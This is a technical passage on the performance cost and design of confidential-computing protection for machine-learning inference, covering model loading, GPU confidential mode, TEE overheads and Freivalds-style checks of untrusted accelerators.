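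OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel confidential servers. The 91 public tests check only the protocol's logic, using artificial certificates and skipping the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in a single ordinary Python process, with a placeholder key. Passing every test shows that the code follows the protocol's rules, but a developer still has to try it on the intended hardware. Even on that hardware, a report signed with a key that an attacker has extracted from a chip would look genuine.

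### Loading a 100 GB model

Once the server has the key, the model's size determines much of the remaining delay. The table gives the time for each operation on 100 GB of weights. The transfer and decryption speeds come from Asad and Grunseid, and the hashing speed is an assumption.

| Operation | Speed | Time for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to the GPU without protection | 51.6 GB/s | 1.9 s |
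| Transfer with protection, higher figure | 10 GB/s | 10 s |
| Transfer with protection, lower figure | 3.5 GB/s | 28.6 s |
| Decrypting the weight file on one core | 13.9 GB/s at most | at least 7.2 s |
| SHA-256 on one core | 0.5 GB/s | 200 s |
| SHA-256 on 16 cores | 8 GB/s | 12.5 s |

Asad and Grunseid do not explain why their two protected speeds differ. The higher one looks more typical, since Yin and Wang measured 11.26 GB/s on a B300 and 10.03 GB/s on the older H200. The assumed hashing speed is consistent with *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), which estimates that a processor can need several minutes to check 100 GB with SHA-256. Processors with special instructions for SHA-256 can be faster. A slow disk can also become the bottleneck, which would make every row irrelevant.

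If the server decrypts the file on one core, hashes it on 16 and then sends it to the GPU at 10 GB/s, the three operations take about 30 seconds. If it overlaps them by hashing one shard while sending another, the total approaches that of the slowest operation, about 12.5 seconds, provided the cores and memory can keep up. The server must not answer any request until the last shard has passed its check.

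The server should hash the copy it will send to the GPU, after that copy has reached protected memory. If it hashes the file on disk and later rereads it, an attacker can swap the file in between. Moving the hashing to the GPU would shorten the time between hashing and use, and reduce the CPU's workload. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) mentions GPU hashing only as a possible future addition to the signing tool.

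The loading software can add far more delay than the encrypted link. With the default loader, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a model of about 63 GB, onto a protected B300. At 11.26 GB/s, the transfer alone would take less than 6 seconds. Using eight threads cut the loading time to 57 seconds, and an existing fast loader cut it to 36 seconds.

They then wrote a loader that copies data through eight CUDA contexts, which are separate working sessions on the GPU. With protection on, copies within one context have to wait for each other, but different contexts can copy at the same time. Creating and removing the eight contexts took 9.1 seconds, so the loader created them in advance and removed them afterwards in the background. Loading then took 8.4 seconds. Asad and Grunseid used only one context, which explains why extra processor threads didn't help them. Their speed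 stayed at 10.2 GB/s with four threads and fell to 5.4 GB/s with 16. Yin and Wang used several processes and reached 34 GB/s. At that speed, copying 100 GB would take about 3 seconds.

All of these loader runs had protection on, so the 34-fold improvement shows how much the software matters and does not measure how much protection slows loading. Yin and Wang warn that their main B300 figures come from single runs, but the improvement is too large to be ordinary variation between runs, and they obtained nearly the same times on a second type of GPU.

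### Cold starts inside a small enclave

Loading takes much longer when the protected memory is too small for the model. In *InferONNX*, Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis ran image classifiers in the first version of Intel's SGX, which protects a single program in a region of memory called an enclave. Their processor left about 100 MB for the enclave, and the supporting software took 59 MB of that. When a program needs more, SGX encrypts parts of its memory, moves them to ordinary memory and decrypts them when the program needs them again.

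In one test, InferONNX read the encrypted model from disk and decrypted it for every request. Small models took 1.37 to 1.82 times as long as when they were already in memory, and large models took 3.84 to about 6.2 times as long. Outside the enclave and without encryption, reading the same large models from disk added 28 to 40% to the time. Most of the extra delay therefore came from decryption and from moving memory in and out of the enclave.

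Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis reduced the delay by dividing each model into parts that fit in the enclave, then loading and running the parts in order. The largest model, EfficientNet V2, has a 451 MB file and had to be divided into 77 parts, which made inference about four times faster. The smallest models ran at almost the same speed as before. The method would still not suit a tight deadline, since EfficientNet V2 took 1.26 seconds even in ordinary, unprotected memory.

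Confidential virtual machines can use far more memory and avoid this limit. InferONNX's enclave contains one interpreter, which reads each model as data. This design is still useful in confidential virtual machines because an operator can change the model without changing the code that the launch hash covers, although the new model file still needs its own check.

### When the start-up cost returns

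Attestation normally adds no delay to individual requests. The hospital's software checks the server's report once. Because the report covers the server's public key, the software can then open an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. Each later message carries a MAC made with that connection's key, and neither side has to contact the attestation service again. NVIDIA also describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up.

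Startup time matters again with autoscaling, in which an operator starts more servers as traffic grows. If a new server takes 60 seconds to become ready and requests exceed existing capacity by two a second, 120 requests are waiting when it is ready. Yin and Wang argue that operators cannot add protected GPUs on demand when loading takes 287 seconds, but can when it takes 8.4 seconds. Their argument is reasonable for traffic that grows over minutes, but a user whose request triggers the start of a server would still wait much longer than the 1.5 seconds that MLCommons allows for DeepSeek-R1's first token. An interactive service therefore needs spare servers that have already loaded the model.

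Changing models on a running server avoids starting a new virtual machine, but the server still has to check and transfer the new weights, and it may need another key. At 10 GB/s, each switch between two 100 GB models would take at least 10 seconds. A GPU with enough memory can hold both models and avoid the transfer. A restart after a fault repeats the whole sequence. In Yin and Wang's tests on a B300 server with several GPUs, setting up or removing a customer's group of GPUs took another 10 to 20 seconds.

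The time needed for the attestation exchange is harder to estimate because NVIDIA gives no figure for it. The operator should measure from the request for a challenge to the arrival of the key, including delays at the attestation service. The operator should also test many servers starting at once, because the broker and the attestation service are busiest then, and a single test under light load would not capture queueing delays.

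### How often to check again

Signatures and launch hashes describe the files and programs at the time of loading. If a memory fault or an attack later changes a weight, the old report remains valid. A new report usually wouldn't show the change either, because the processor signs the same launch hashes with a new random number. Detecting the change requires checking memory while the model runs.

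Repeating attestation is still useful because it can show that the same approved software is in place after a restart and that its firmware has not since been revoked. It can also reveal programs loaded after launch if the system adds their hashes to a measurement register. The operator should therefore repeat attestation after every restart, software update or change of GPU, and whenever a manufacturer revokes a key or firmware version.

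A time limit triggers a new check even if the operator missed an event that required one. If the limit is one hour, a server with newly revoked firmware can keep working for up to an hour. A ten-second limit would shorten that period, but a 30-second outage of the attestation service could then stop every server. The server can avoid delaying requests by starting the next check in the background well before the last result expires. Pausing work for a two-second check would delay about 20 requests each time in a service that receives ten a second.

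A car may start in an underground car park with no connection, so it cannot wait for a remote verifier. It has to check its software and weights locally at each start, using keys and minimum version numbers stored in the chip, and send its report to the maker when it next goes online.

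## Running the model on a confidential GPU

Once the server has loaded the model, every request still travels from the confidential virtual machine to the GPU and back. The host's operator controls part of that route, so both ends encrypt and authenticate what they send. The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost its normal speed, so most of the added delay on a single GPU comes from submitting work and reading back results. The length of that delay depends largely on the serving software.

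### The path from the virtual machine to the GPU

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. The two exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can reach and that the host can also read and change. When the hospital's prompt arrives, the system takes these steps:

1. The driver in the virtual machine encrypts the prompt with AES-GCM, a method that also produces a MAC, and writes the result to the bounce buffer.
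2. A copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves data, fetches it over the PCIe bus, checks the MAC and decrypts the prompt into protected GPU memory.
3. The driver submits commands for the operations to run, and the GPU authenticates them.
4. The GPU computes on unencrypted data.
5. A copy engine encrypts the result and writes it to the bounce buffer, where the driver collects, checks and decrypts it.

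The encryption also protects against replayed messages. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains that both ends count their messages and use the count in the encryption. The receiver checks each message using its own count, so a recorded message fails the check if an attacker sends it again.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the H100's design from NVIDIA's open-source drivers, its patents and their own experiments. At start-up, the driver and the GPU agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it, with separate keys for different engines and directions of data transfer. A firewall then blocks the host from protected GPU memory and from most of the GPU's control registers. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read the whole 16 MB register space four bytes at a time. With protection on, 99.78%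 of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned a value. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of these exposures matter.

The driver and the GPU encrypt the contents of their management commands, but the host can still read and change the headers and pointers of the queue that carries them. By changing a pointer, an attacker might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues describe this as a possible partial loss of integrity but do not report carrying out such an attack. The signal that the GPU has finished erasing memory is also unprotected, so a malicious host could tamper with it. Gu and colleagues disclosed these findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue's control data. They tested only one H100 with two driver versions, and later drivers may behave differently.

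### Is the GPU's memory encrypted?

The H100 uses access control to protect the GPU's memory. Nertney says the contents are not encrypted because the memory sits in the same package as the GPU chip, where common attack tools such as interposers, which record signals between a device and its connector, cannot easily reach it. The hardware also prevents a computing unit that has used protected memory from accessing anything outside that memory. When the operator switches confidential mode on or off, the GPU resets and erases its memory before anyone can use it again.

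The memory inside the GPU package is not encrypted or protected by MACs, so someone who managed to probe it could read the weights, or change them without a MAC check revealing the change. NVIDIA does not aim to protect against such sophisticated physical attacks. Gu and colleagues also exclude them, and note that opening the package is likely to destroy the chip.

Public evidence does not settle whether the B200 encrypts data in its memory. Asad and Grunseid's introduction says that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of encrypted paths includes only PCIe copies, the command channel and the links between GPUs. In release notes for another Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, NVIDIA states that the card encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory. That card's memory is outside the GPU package, whereas the B200's is inside it, as on the H100.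 A designer should therefore assume that only access control protects the B200's memory unless NVIDIA documents otherwise.

### Why submitting work takes longer

A kernel is a function that runs on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication, and a language model runs many of them for each token. On the B200, protection adds about 12 µs to each submission. Waiting for the GPU to finish took about 1.6 µs with or without protection, so the extra delay comes from the submission.

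Asad and Grunseid checked this figure against a real model, Qwen3.5-9B, on one B200. They used vLLM, a common serving program, and processed eight requests together. The server produced 1,772 tokens a second without protection and 1,179 with it. Each decoding step produces one token for each request, so the time per step follows from these rates:

- Without protection: 8 / 1,772 = 4.51 ms
- With protection: 8 / 1,179 = 6.79 ms
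- Increase: 2.28 ms

As calculated earlier, 185 submissions account for almost all of this increase. This supports the explanation but is not a fully independent test, because Asad and Grunseid got 185 by dividing the measured increase by the amount each submission adds. They then noted that 185 is also the number of pieces into which vLLM splits the step.

The encryption calculations took only 0.5% of the processor's time during decoding. Asad and Grunseid say the delay comes from the encrypted channel to the GPU system processor, a small controller on the GPU. Gu and colleagues found that on the H100 this controller exchanges messages only with the part of the driver that runs in the operating system's kernel, while programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system for GPUs, also obtain keys for other engines. They could not trace how CUDA submits ordinary work because part of its software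 is closed-source. The route that work takes on the B200 therefore remains uncertain, but the measured delay does not depend on it. NVIDIA also says that secure work submission is often a larger source of delay in inference than the lower transfer speed.

### Recording a step as one CUDA graph

A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU operations. A program records the sequence once and can then submit all of it with a single command. Asad and Grunseid measured the benefit with a small test program that imitates a decoding step. The program has 36 layers of five matrix multiplications each, plus one final multiplication, for a total of 181 kernels.

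| Method of submission | Without protection | With protection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each kernel separately | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 2.41 |
| One CUDA graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 1.04 |

The graph removed about 98% of the delay that protection had added. Without protection, it shortened the step by only 5%, so a developer who tests on an ordinary GPU may see little reason to use a graph.

The test also shows that 12 µs can underestimate the delay per kernel. Submitting the kernels separately added 3.71 ms, or about 20 µs per kernel. Asad and Grunseid advise treating 12 µs as a minimum because the delay was longer with eight GPUs in one protected group.

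Serving programs often cannot record a whole step. In Asad and Grunseid's test, vLLM split the recording at every attention layer, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, so about 185 submissions remained. With graph recording turned off completely, the same model took 33 ms per step without protection and 63 ms with it.

### Reading back each token

After every step, the server copies the new tokens from the GPU to send them to users and decide which replies have finished. SGLang, another serving program, normally makes this copy in the background while the GPU starts the next step. With protection on, the copy passes through the encrypted bounce buffer and SGLang has to wait for it, so the GPU is idle between steps.

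Asad and Grunseid measured this effect with Qwen3-8B on one B200, using a released version of SGLang and 64 concurrent requests.

| Measure | Without protection | With protection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 259 ms | 409 ms | +58% |
| Time per output token | 5.48 ms | 8.28 ms | +51% |
| Tokens per second | 11,137 | 6,805 | −39% |
| GPU utilisation | 74% | 57% | −17 points |
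| Power | 687 W | 543 W | −21% |

For a 500-token reply, the extra 2.8 ms per token adds 1.4 seconds. The lower power reading is consistent with the GPU spending more time waiting.

The result for a second model is consistent with this explanation. Nemotron-3-Super-120B needs the result of one step before it can begin the next, so SGLang turns off the background copy in both modes. Protection therefore had no overlap to remove, and it reduced throughput by only 1.7 to 2.8%.

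The main patch moves the copy to a separate worker thread so that the program can prepare the next step during the copy. Asad and Grunseid also stopped SGLang from requesting pinned memory, which is processor memory that a GPU can normally access directly, because it doesn't help in this confidential virtual machine. With the patches, Qwen2.5-72B on one B200 lost less than 1% of its throughput at every load from 1 to 32 concurrent requests, with 1,024 input tokens and 256 output tokens. Across ten other combinations of input and output length, the median loss was 1.2% and the largest was 6.5%.

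Comparing this result with the earlier 39% loss would exaggerate the patches' benefit, because the 72-billion-parameter model is larger and takes longer over each step, so a fixed delay would be a smaller share of its time even without the patches. In a direct comparison, which is better evidence, the worker thread reduced time per output token on one GPU from 8.68 ms to 5.63 ms, about the unprotected speed. Asad and Grunseid do not name the model in that comparison, but both times are close to those of Qwen3-8B. In June 2026 they reported that the worker thread was not yet standard in released serving programs, so an operator should check for it before relying on the lower figures.

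### Encrypted links between GPUs

Operators spread a model over several GPUs when it is too large for one or when they want faster answers. In tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of every layer, and the GPUs then combine their results. Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their subnetworks, called experts, for each token. Each GPU holds different experts, and the system sends each token to the GPUs that hold the experts it needs. In data parallelism, different GPUs handle different requests.

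Traffic between GPUs runs over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between them. The H100 encrypts the data and passes it through bounce buffers in unprotected GPU memory, according to Nertney, while the B200 encrypts traffic on the link itself. On the B200, Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced the speed of direct copies by 11 to 18%. They report a loss of about 10% for operations that combine results from several GPUs, but the speeds they give for the most common one, 156 GB/s with encryption and 185 GB/s without, work out to a loss of 16%.

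Protection slows small messages more. It raised the median time for a short write to another GPU from 3.7 to 14.5 µs. In a hypothetical model with 60 layers and two exchanges per layer, that could add 1.3 ms to every token if nothing else happened during the wait. The real effect can be much smaller. With one request at a time, MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, ran on eight B200s at 173 tokens a second without protection and 177 with it, a difference within the variation between runs. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to the exchanges overlapping with the time the GPUs spend reading memory.

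Overhead is higher during prefill, when the model processes the whole prompt before producing its first token and tensor parallelism sends large amounts of data between the GPUs. The next table gives results for MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs with 1,024 input tokens and 32 concurrent requests. The last column is calculated from the reported token rates, assuming that 32 requests were always in progress.

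| Output tokens | Throughput loss | Added time per request |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 14.4% | 0.81 s |
| 512 | 10.1% | 0.80 s |
| 1,024 | 7.0% | 0.97 s |
| 2,048 | 1.1% | 0.28 s |

The last row comes from a single run. The repeated runs described earlier, with losses of 2.8 and 3.6%, imply an added time of 0.7 to 0.9 seconds. The added time is therefore roughly constant, which fits the explanation that prefill causes most of it. The percentage is smaller for a long reply, but the user still waits almost a second longer for the full answer.

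The delay should be much shorter on a quieter server. While the busy server handles one request, about 32 prompts pass through prefill, and each can hold up the others. If prefill accounts for the whole 0.8 seconds, each prompt adds about 25 ms. A request running alone would then wait about 25 ms longer, though nobody has measured this directly.

How the operator divides the model across GPUs also affects the overhead of long prompts. Asad and Grunseid tested two models with 32 concurrent requests and 256 output tokens. MiniMax-M2.7 ran on four GPUs with two-way tensor parallelism in its attention layers. Qwen3.5-397B ran on eight GPUs with data and expert parallelism instead of tensor parallelism.

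| Input tokens | Loss with tensor parallelism | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 | 14.5% | 1.9% |

With tensor parallelism, longer prompts create more encrypted traffic between GPUs. Without it, the attention layers don't need to exchange this data, and the remaining delay becomes a smaller share of the calculation as prompts get longer. The comparison uses different models and different numbers of GPUs, so the opposite trends are more informative than the gap in any one row. Asad and Grunseid also turned off some optimisations for this test. With their recommended settings, MiniMax-M2.7 showed no measurable performance loss on prompts of 32,000 tokens with replies of 2,048 tokens, even with tensor parallelism across eight GPUs.

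Using four GPUs instead of eight reduced the loss for long replies but not for short ones. With 2,048 output tokens, four GPUs lost 1.5% and delivered 94% of the throughput of eight. With 256 output tokens, four GPUs lost 15%, about the same as eight. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a newer system, Vera Rubin NVL72, which extends the protected area across 72 GPUs. The company claims nearly the same performance as without encryption, but results from eight GPUs cannot confirm that for 72.

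### Running the model on the processor alone

A designer can avoid the GPU link by running the model in a TEE on the main processor. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on Intel processors with built-in matrix units. They compared SGX enclaves with TDX virtual machines. Overall, throughput fell by less than 10% and latency rose by less than 20%. On an H100 GPU, protection reduced throughput by 4 to 8%, and the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs.

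On a single CPU, SGX added an overhead of about 5 to 6% and TDX about 6 to 11%. Running the model in an ordinary virtual machine accounted for 2 to 5 percentage points of the TDX overhead. When the model ran across two CPUs, the TDX overhead rose to between 12 and 24%. This was partly because the CPUs encrypt the traffic between them, and partly because the protection software did not properly support placing data in the memory nearest to the CPU that uses it.

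A model can respond too slowly even when the percentage overhead is small. Chrapek and colleagues set a limit of 200 ms per word, roughly reading speed, and the 70-billion-parameter model missed it. The interactive DeepSeek-R1 test described earlier allows only 15 ms per token. The processor is better suited to small models, such as a fraud scorer, or to slower text generation where cost matters more. Chrapek and colleagues found that it can be cheaper than a confidential GPU. They also left about 0.64% of the measurements out of their token-latency plots as outliers, which they link to variation in memory encryption. A system with a 99.9th-percentile target would have to count those delays.

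### EnclaveX and the H200

A confidential virtual machine keeps out the host's administrator, but not everyone with access to the virtual machine itself. Many cloud customers use Kubernetes, software that starts and manages containers, and a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside the virtual machine. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep keys from that administrator. A module in the virtual machine's operating system hashes the AI program and signs the hash, and a key service gives the program its keys only if the hash is on an approved list. The operating system also blocks memory dumps. EnclaveX does not encrypt the program's memory a second time, so its protection depends on the operating system, which remains in the TCB.

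EnclaveX caused no measurable slowdown beyond that of the confidential virtual machine and GPU. Attesting the virtual machine and the GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, and checking the program took another 0.015 seconds. Schambach and colleagues ran the verifier on the same machine, with certificates already stored there, so a remote verifier would take longer. They also had to skip some checks because the hardware was a pre-production model and the verifier did not recognise all of the GPU's measurements.

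The underlying hardware protection added much more overhead. Schambach and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 with and without it, and they report a throughput overhead of 35.0 to 62.8%. Protection increased the interval between tokens by 35.2 to 73.9% and the time to first token by 11.2 to 38.3%. The overhead was greatest with small batches and short prompts, which are typical of urgent requests.

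An interval that is 35.2% longer would by itself reduce throughput by only 26%, so the two reported throughput percentages either include other delays or use the protected speed as their base. Schambach and colleagues attribute the slowdown to encrypted copies between processor and GPU, but their measurements do not separate the time spent copying from the time spent submitting kernels. A small model with 8-bit weights also finishes each step quickly, which makes any fixed delay a large share of the total.

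### Why published overheads range from 1% to 40%

| Measured by | Hardware and model | Reported cost of protection | Authors' connection to the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, language-model inference | 4–8% of throughput | University researchers |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, Qwen3-8B, released software | 34–39% of throughput | Work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company |
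| Asad and Grunseid | B200, Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | Under 1% at most loads, 6.5% at worst | Same |
| NVIDIA | B300, Qwen3.5-397B, patched software | 1.0–7.5% of throughput | Sells the GPUs |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200, Llama 3.1 8B | 35.0–62.8% throughput overhead | Some work for Scontain, which develops the software EnclaveX uses, or for a cloud provider |

Much of this range comes from differences in step length. An extra 2.28 ms is 51% of a 4.51 ms step but only 10% of a 22 ms step. Larger models and batches have longer steps, and long replies spread the prefill time over more tokens. The software determines how many delays occur in each step and whether the GPU waits for them. Queueing can enlarge the difference further, as the H100 load study showed.

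Reported percentages are also hard to compare because authors calculate them differently. If a step takes 50% longer, throughput falls by 33%, so one author can report an overhead of 50% and another a loss of 33% for the same run. A designer should convert each result to milliseconds per step or per request before comparing it with a latency budget.

Companies that sell confidential computing have a reason to emphasise the low overhead figures. NVIDIA tested a very large model with patched software, which tends to produce a small percentage overhead, and NVIDIA's results table omits time to first token, though the company lists it among the measures it collected. But commercial interest does not explain the whole range of results. Asad and Grunseid published some of the worst figures as well as the best, and the EnclaveX overheads are the highest in the table. Schambach and colleagues had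 less reason to minimise the hardware's overhead, because their main claim was that EnclaveX adds nothing to it.

### Settings for short, urgent requests

Large batches and long outputs make the percentage look better, but a service that must return short answers quickly has to reduce the delay itself. If the model fits on one GPU, the operator should first consider keeping it there, which avoids encrypted links between GPUs. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, and Asad and Grunseid ran a 120-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights on a single card. But one GPU computes more slowly than several, so the operator should compare complete response times.

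The serving program should read tokens back through a separate worker thread and use CUDA graphs for both prefill and decoding. In the Nemotron tests with 16 concurrent requests, adding graphs for prefill reduced the average time to first token from 1,114 to 380 ms on the protected server and from 1,058 to 355 ms on the unprotected one. These savings were far larger than the delay that protection added, which was 56 ms without prefill graphs and 25 ms with them.

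Small models benefit even more from graphs. In the earlier example of a 1 ms control loop, 40 separate submissions took almost half the time, while submitting one graph would add only about 0.01 ms. The program should also combine small copies, because each one adds a fixed delay. At the speed Asad and Grunseid measured for 4 KB transfers, one copy takes about 31 µs, so the two copies needed to send a card transaction to a fraud model and read back its score would use 6% of a 1 ms deadline.

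Weights and key-value caches should stay in GPU memory. Some serving programs save GPU memory by moving part of them to CPU memory, but every retrieval then has to use the slow encrypted path. If a mixture-of-experts model needs several GPUs, the operator should test expert and data parallelism before tensor parallelism, especially for long prompts.

A service with irregular traffic must also keep the GPU driver loaded between requests. Nertney explains that unloading it destroys the shared keys, and that the H100 then needs a reset before it can establish new ones. NVIDIA provides a background program that keeps the driver loaded. Without it, the first request after a quiet period might have to wait for the GPU to reset.

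### Direct device assignment

The bounce buffer exists because today's confidential virtual machines do not let the GPU access their private memory. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard for admitting a device to the virtual machine's protected area. With TDISP, the GPU could read and write private memory directly after the virtual machine has verified it, and the hardware at both ends would encrypt and authenticate the traffic. Intel's version is called TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

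Schambach and colleagues reported in 2026 that NVIDIA did not yet support either version for its confidential GPUs. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their B200 system. They expect TDISP to remove the detour through the bounce buffer and reduce the overhead it causes. TDISP could also let network cards exchange data directly with GPUs, which confidential mode currently blocks. Some large services run prefill and decoding on separate servers and need these direct transfers to move the key-value cache quickly between them.

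The effect on the 12 µs submission delay is less certain. Hardware encryption on the link might let the driver submit commands without encrypting them in software, but these studies did not measure such a system with a B200. TDISP covers the connection between the virtual machine and its devices, so the overhead of encrypting NVLink traffic would remain. Direct access would also let a compromised GPU reach the virtual machine's private memory, so it becomes more important to verify the GPU before admitting it.

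## Checking an untrusted accelerator from a trusted processor

Many accelerators lack the hardware that confidential GPUs require. A phone or an older server may have a processor with a TEE next to a GPU that accepts commands from whoever controls the operating system. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for verifying commercial language models, points out that attestation based on confidential GPUs does not extend to other AI chips such as TPUs and Trainium. Without a confidential accelerator, a designer can run the whole model in the TEE, run only some layers there, or let the accelerator do the arithmetic and have the TEE check the results.

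### Running the whole model in the TEE

Running everything in the TEE keeps the accelerator out of the TCB, but it can be very slow. In *Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Inference in Trusted Execution Environments*, Truong, Gallagher and colleagues (2021) ran VGG-16, an image classifier that needs over 1 GB of memory, in small SGX enclaves. With 28 MB of protected memory and one virtual processor, an inference took 84.6 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds outside the enclave. As in the InferONNX tests, the enclave kept moving encrypted data in and out of its memory, about 1.8 million times for a single layer.

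Truong and colleagues then divided the layers into pieces that fit in the enclave and compressed the largest weight matrices, which cut the time to 3.5 seconds. On a larger machine, with 168 MB and eight virtual processors, the same changes cut the time from 4.4 to 1.7 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds outside the enclave. The remaining overhead is 9% on the small machine and 106% on the large one, although the large one takes about half as long.

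Even when a model fits in protected memory, a processor is much slower than an accelerator. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) reports that MobileNet, a small image classifier, processed 16 images a second in an SGX enclave and 900 on an unprotected GPU.

### Running selected layers in the TEE

A designer can reduce the work in the TEE by running only some layers there, but each entry and exit takes time. VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Deep Learning*, estimated this cost for TrustZone, the TEE in most Arm-based phones. Protected programs could use only about 7 MB of memory, so they considered loading and running a model one layer at a time. Their example was LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits. It has 11 layers and took 8.23 ms on a Raspberry Pi 3 without protection. Entering and leaving the TEE for every layer makes 22 switches:

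- Switches: 22 × 75.1 µs = 1.65 ms
- Decryption: 191,790 × 163.7 ns = 31.40 ms
- Added time: 33.05 ms

By this estimate, protection makes inference take five times as long, and decryption accounts for 95% of the added time. The decryption figure is probably far too high, because it seems to come from multiplying the number of bytes in the model's files (191,790) by the time VanNostrand and colleagues give per block (163.7 ns). If a block is 16 bytes, as in the common cipher AES, decryption takes about 2 ms and the total added time is 3.6 ms. A model this small would also fit in the 7 MB, so the TEE could decrypt it once at start-up and keep it.

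The switching time is more reliable because it was measured directly, although the Raspberry Pi 3 lacks the hardware that separates protected memory from ordinary memory. The 22 switches alone would take longer than the 1 ms available in the industrial control loop described earlier.

Splitting a model also leaves the layers outside the TEE unprotected. AegisDNN keeps the most critical layers in the TEE and runs as many others on the GPU as it needs to meet a deadline. It does not check the GPU's results. An attacker who changes a layer on the GPU can therefore send false data to the TEE, which then computes the remaining layers correctly but from false inputs.

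### Freivalds' check

The TEE can check a matrix multiplication with far less work than it takes to perform one. Rusins Freivalds published the method in 1977. Suppose the GPU receives matrices A and B and returns C, which should equal AB. The TEE picks a secret random vector r and tests whether

Cr = A(Br).

If C = AB, the two sides are always equal. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while the check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times and takes 3n². For n = 4,096, that is about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

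Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. The correct product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. With r = (1, 1):

- Br = (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15)
- A(Br) = (11 + 30, 33 + 60) = (41, 93)
- Cr = (19 + 22, 43 + 50) = (41, 93)

The results match. If the GPU returns 51 instead of 50, Cr becomes (41, 94) and the check fails. With r = (1, 0), however, both sides equal (19, 43) and the check misses the error, because the zero in r removes the second column of C from the calculation.

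To find how often this can happen, let D = C − AB be the error. The check passes only if Dr = 0. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry d that is not zero, in some column j. For the row that contains d, the check requires

d × r_j + (the other terms in that row) = 0.

Whatever the other terms add up to, at most one value of r_j satisfies this equation. If the TEE chooses each entry of r at random from N possible values, a wrong result therefore passes with probability at most 1/N. With k independent vectors, the probability is at most 1/N^k. In the example, if the entries can only be 0 or 1, two of the four possible vectors miss the error, so it passes with probability 1/2, which equals the 1/N limit.

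The vector r must stay secret until the GPU returns its result. An attacker who knew that r = (1, 1) could change the second row of C from (43, 50) to (44, 49). Both versions of the row add up to 93, so the check would pass.

### Preparing the check for fixed weights

Tramèr and Boneh used Freivalds' check in Slalom to verify a neural network's computations. A typical layer multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W to produce y = xW. For a single input, the check as described saves no work, because computing Wr takes as many multiplications as computing xW. A server can compute Wr once for a large batch, but an urgent request often arrives alone.

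Slalom avoids this cost because the weights are the same for every request. The TEE chooses r in advance, computes q = Wr once and stores both. For each request it only has to test whether

y · r = x · q.

With the earlier numbers, taking x as the first row of A and W as B gives x = (1, 2) and y = (19, 22). The stored vector is q = (11, 15), and both sides equal 41. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this test takes 8,192 multiplications, while computing the layer takes 16.8 million.

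The TEE can use the same random vector r for many layers and requests because the GPU never sees it. The upper bound on the chance of missing an error grows in proportion to the number of checks. Tramèr and Boneh used two vectors, with each entry drawn from about a million values, so a wrong layer passes with a probability of about 2^−40. For a 50-layer network, the chance of accepting a wrong result is at most about 1 in 22 billion.

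Storing q instead of W also saves memory, cutting the data the enclave needs for VGG16 from 550 MB to 36 MB. The TEE still has to compute q from the approved weights. After that, if an attacker or a hardware fault changes the GPU's copy of the weights in a way that affects the result, the check almost always fails.

### Exact arithmetic and nonlinear layers

Freivalds' check compares two calculations that should give exactly the same number, but ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds after each step. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU adds numbers in a different order from the TEE, so an exact comparison would reject many correct results. Allowing a small difference would prevent these false alarms but let an attacker make small changes undetected.

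Slalom therefore uses integers. It multiplies each weight and input by 256 and rounds the result, then checks the layers using arithmetic modulo the prime 2^24 − 3. This prime is larger than any value in the tested models, so no result wraps around. Rounding lowered accuracy from 71.0% to 70.6% for VGG16 and from 76.9% to 76.4% for ResNet-50, a deeper classifier. A model with a wider range of values could lose more accuracy.

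The check works only for linear operations, in which the output for a sum of inputs equals the sum of their separate outputs. Neural networks also have nonlinear operations between their linear layers. The most common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, and a random combination of its outputs cannot confirm the individual values. Slalom therefore computes the nonlinear operations in the TEE. In VGG16, they make up only about 1.5% of the computation on one processor thread, but the TEE needs the output of every linear layer to do them, so more than 50 MB moves between the TEE and the GPU for each image.

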